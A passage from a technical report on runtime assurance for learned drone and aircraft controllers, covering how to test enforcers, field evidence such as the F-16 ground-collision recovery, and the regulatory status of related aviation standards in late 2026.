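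| Time to default action | Measure from the start of the period to the hover command's arrival at the flight controller | At most 50 ms |
| Mission loss | Compare the area surveyed with and without enforcers | A limit chosen by the operator |

Unneeded interventions have two causes that testers should separate. The first is sensor error. If the measured position can be off by up to 0.5 m, the enforcer needs a safety margin and has to reject some commands that were in fact safe. Only better sensors will reduce these rejections. The second is a fault in the enforcer. If a command was safe even according to the enforcer's own readings and limits, the enforcer's test is too strict or its code is wrong. The number of unneeded interventions also doesn't measure mission loss, as the highway experiment by Bombarda and colleagues showed.

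Testers should measure the time to the default action on the link to the flight controller, because the enforcer's log would not include a delay after the command leaves the enforcer. The longest time is more useful than the average, because a drone that usually hovers within 46 ms but once took 120 ms has broken the timing guarantee.

If 300 injected hangs produce no violation, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such hangs would cause one. This figure applies only to hangs like the injected ones, in similar states and wind.

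### Aircraft that have used runtime assurance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the F-16 received in autumn 2014, saved the unconscious student pilot in May 2016. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed an order to recover as the student passed 12,500 feet and repeated it at 11,000 feet. A cockpit voice called out the altitude just before 11,000 feet and commanded the pilot to pull up at about 8,000 feet. The student was unconscious and could not respond to any of these warnings. The automatic recovery began at about 9,000 feet, at the same time as the instructor's third call.

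At its average descent rate during the dive, the aircraft was little more than three seconds from the ground when the system recovered it. This is good evidence that an enforcer can work where a monitor fails. It does not give a success rate, which would require the total flight hours, every activation, the recoveries pilots did not need and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

There is less evidence for learned taxiing. In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated runtime assurance for an aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network. They combined several different monitors with formally synthesised critical components, and the system kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. The demonstration is useful as a fault-injection test with a realistic fault, but it provides little evidence of how often the monitors would fail in daily use at an airport.

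Dill and colleagues flew Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone close to buildings, where satellite positioning is less reliable. Safeguard carries its own receiver and can use a second positioning system with ground transmitters. Their paper reports the aims of the flights but no failure counts.

### What regulators accept in late 2026

Regulators have not yet decided how to approve a learned controller paired with an enforcer. One published standard covers the enforcement architecture, but most documents on AI itself are drafts or statements of approach.

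| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Runtime assurance for aircraft with complex functions | Active, last updated in November 2021 |
| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed; comments closed in March, replies still pending in September |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Proposed; comments closed on 12 August |
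| FAA's AI roadmap | Principles for the safety assurance of AI | Published in July 2024 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Development and assurance of machine-learning systems | Draft, due on 31 December |

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the closest match for the fenced drone. It describes an architecture that uses runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are unassured or too complex, including off-the-shelf software not developed to aerospace standards. The standard originally covered only unmanned aircraft, but the 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and research institutes, described the revision while it was under way.

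A published standard does not automatically have regulatory approval. The FAA, the US regulator, accepts particular standards by formal notice. For example, FAA (2025) accepted ASTM's specification for small aeroplanes, with some changes, as a means of complying with its rules. An applicant who relies on F3269 should therefore find out early whether the authority will accept it for that project. A newer guide, ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026), gives applicants and authorities a shared vocabulary for such discussions.

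In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects existing rules to be adequate for AI that stays fixed during operation, because those rules require a system to perform its function and limit the effects of failure, however it works inside. But the FAA considers its detailed software guidance inadequate, because it has engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. Until new methods exist, the FAA agrees terms with each company in papers written for each project. The 2026 US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which covers work from 2021 to 2024, assessed runtime assurance among other methods and recommended new standards specific to AI.

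Under the FAA's roadmap, each new version of a learned component goes through safety assurance. If a team's enforcer gives the same guarantee for any controller, the team has a good argument for a short review after retraining, but it can't assume the FAA will skip the review.

In Europe, EASA's proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), and a second proposal is to adapt the requirements to individual areas of aviation. The first proposal does not cover the fenced drone, which surveys a field with little or no human intervention and so belongs to EASA's Level 3, or advanced automation. EASA addressed that level, along with reinforcement learning, only in the June 2026 draft of its concept paper, which is technical guidance and not a rule. The draft's questions for applicants are still useful preparation.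 For example, authorities should ask whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment.

The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, covers how engineers develop and assure the learned component itself. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers, is due in June 2027.

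A small drone is probably the easiest place to start. The FAA wants to gain experience with AI in lower-risk aircraft first and names small uncrewed aircraft as ideal for this. It suggests that design assurance level D, the second lowest of five, may be enough for these aircraft, even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. The fenced drone's enforcers are simple enough that their developers could reasonably aim for a higher level.
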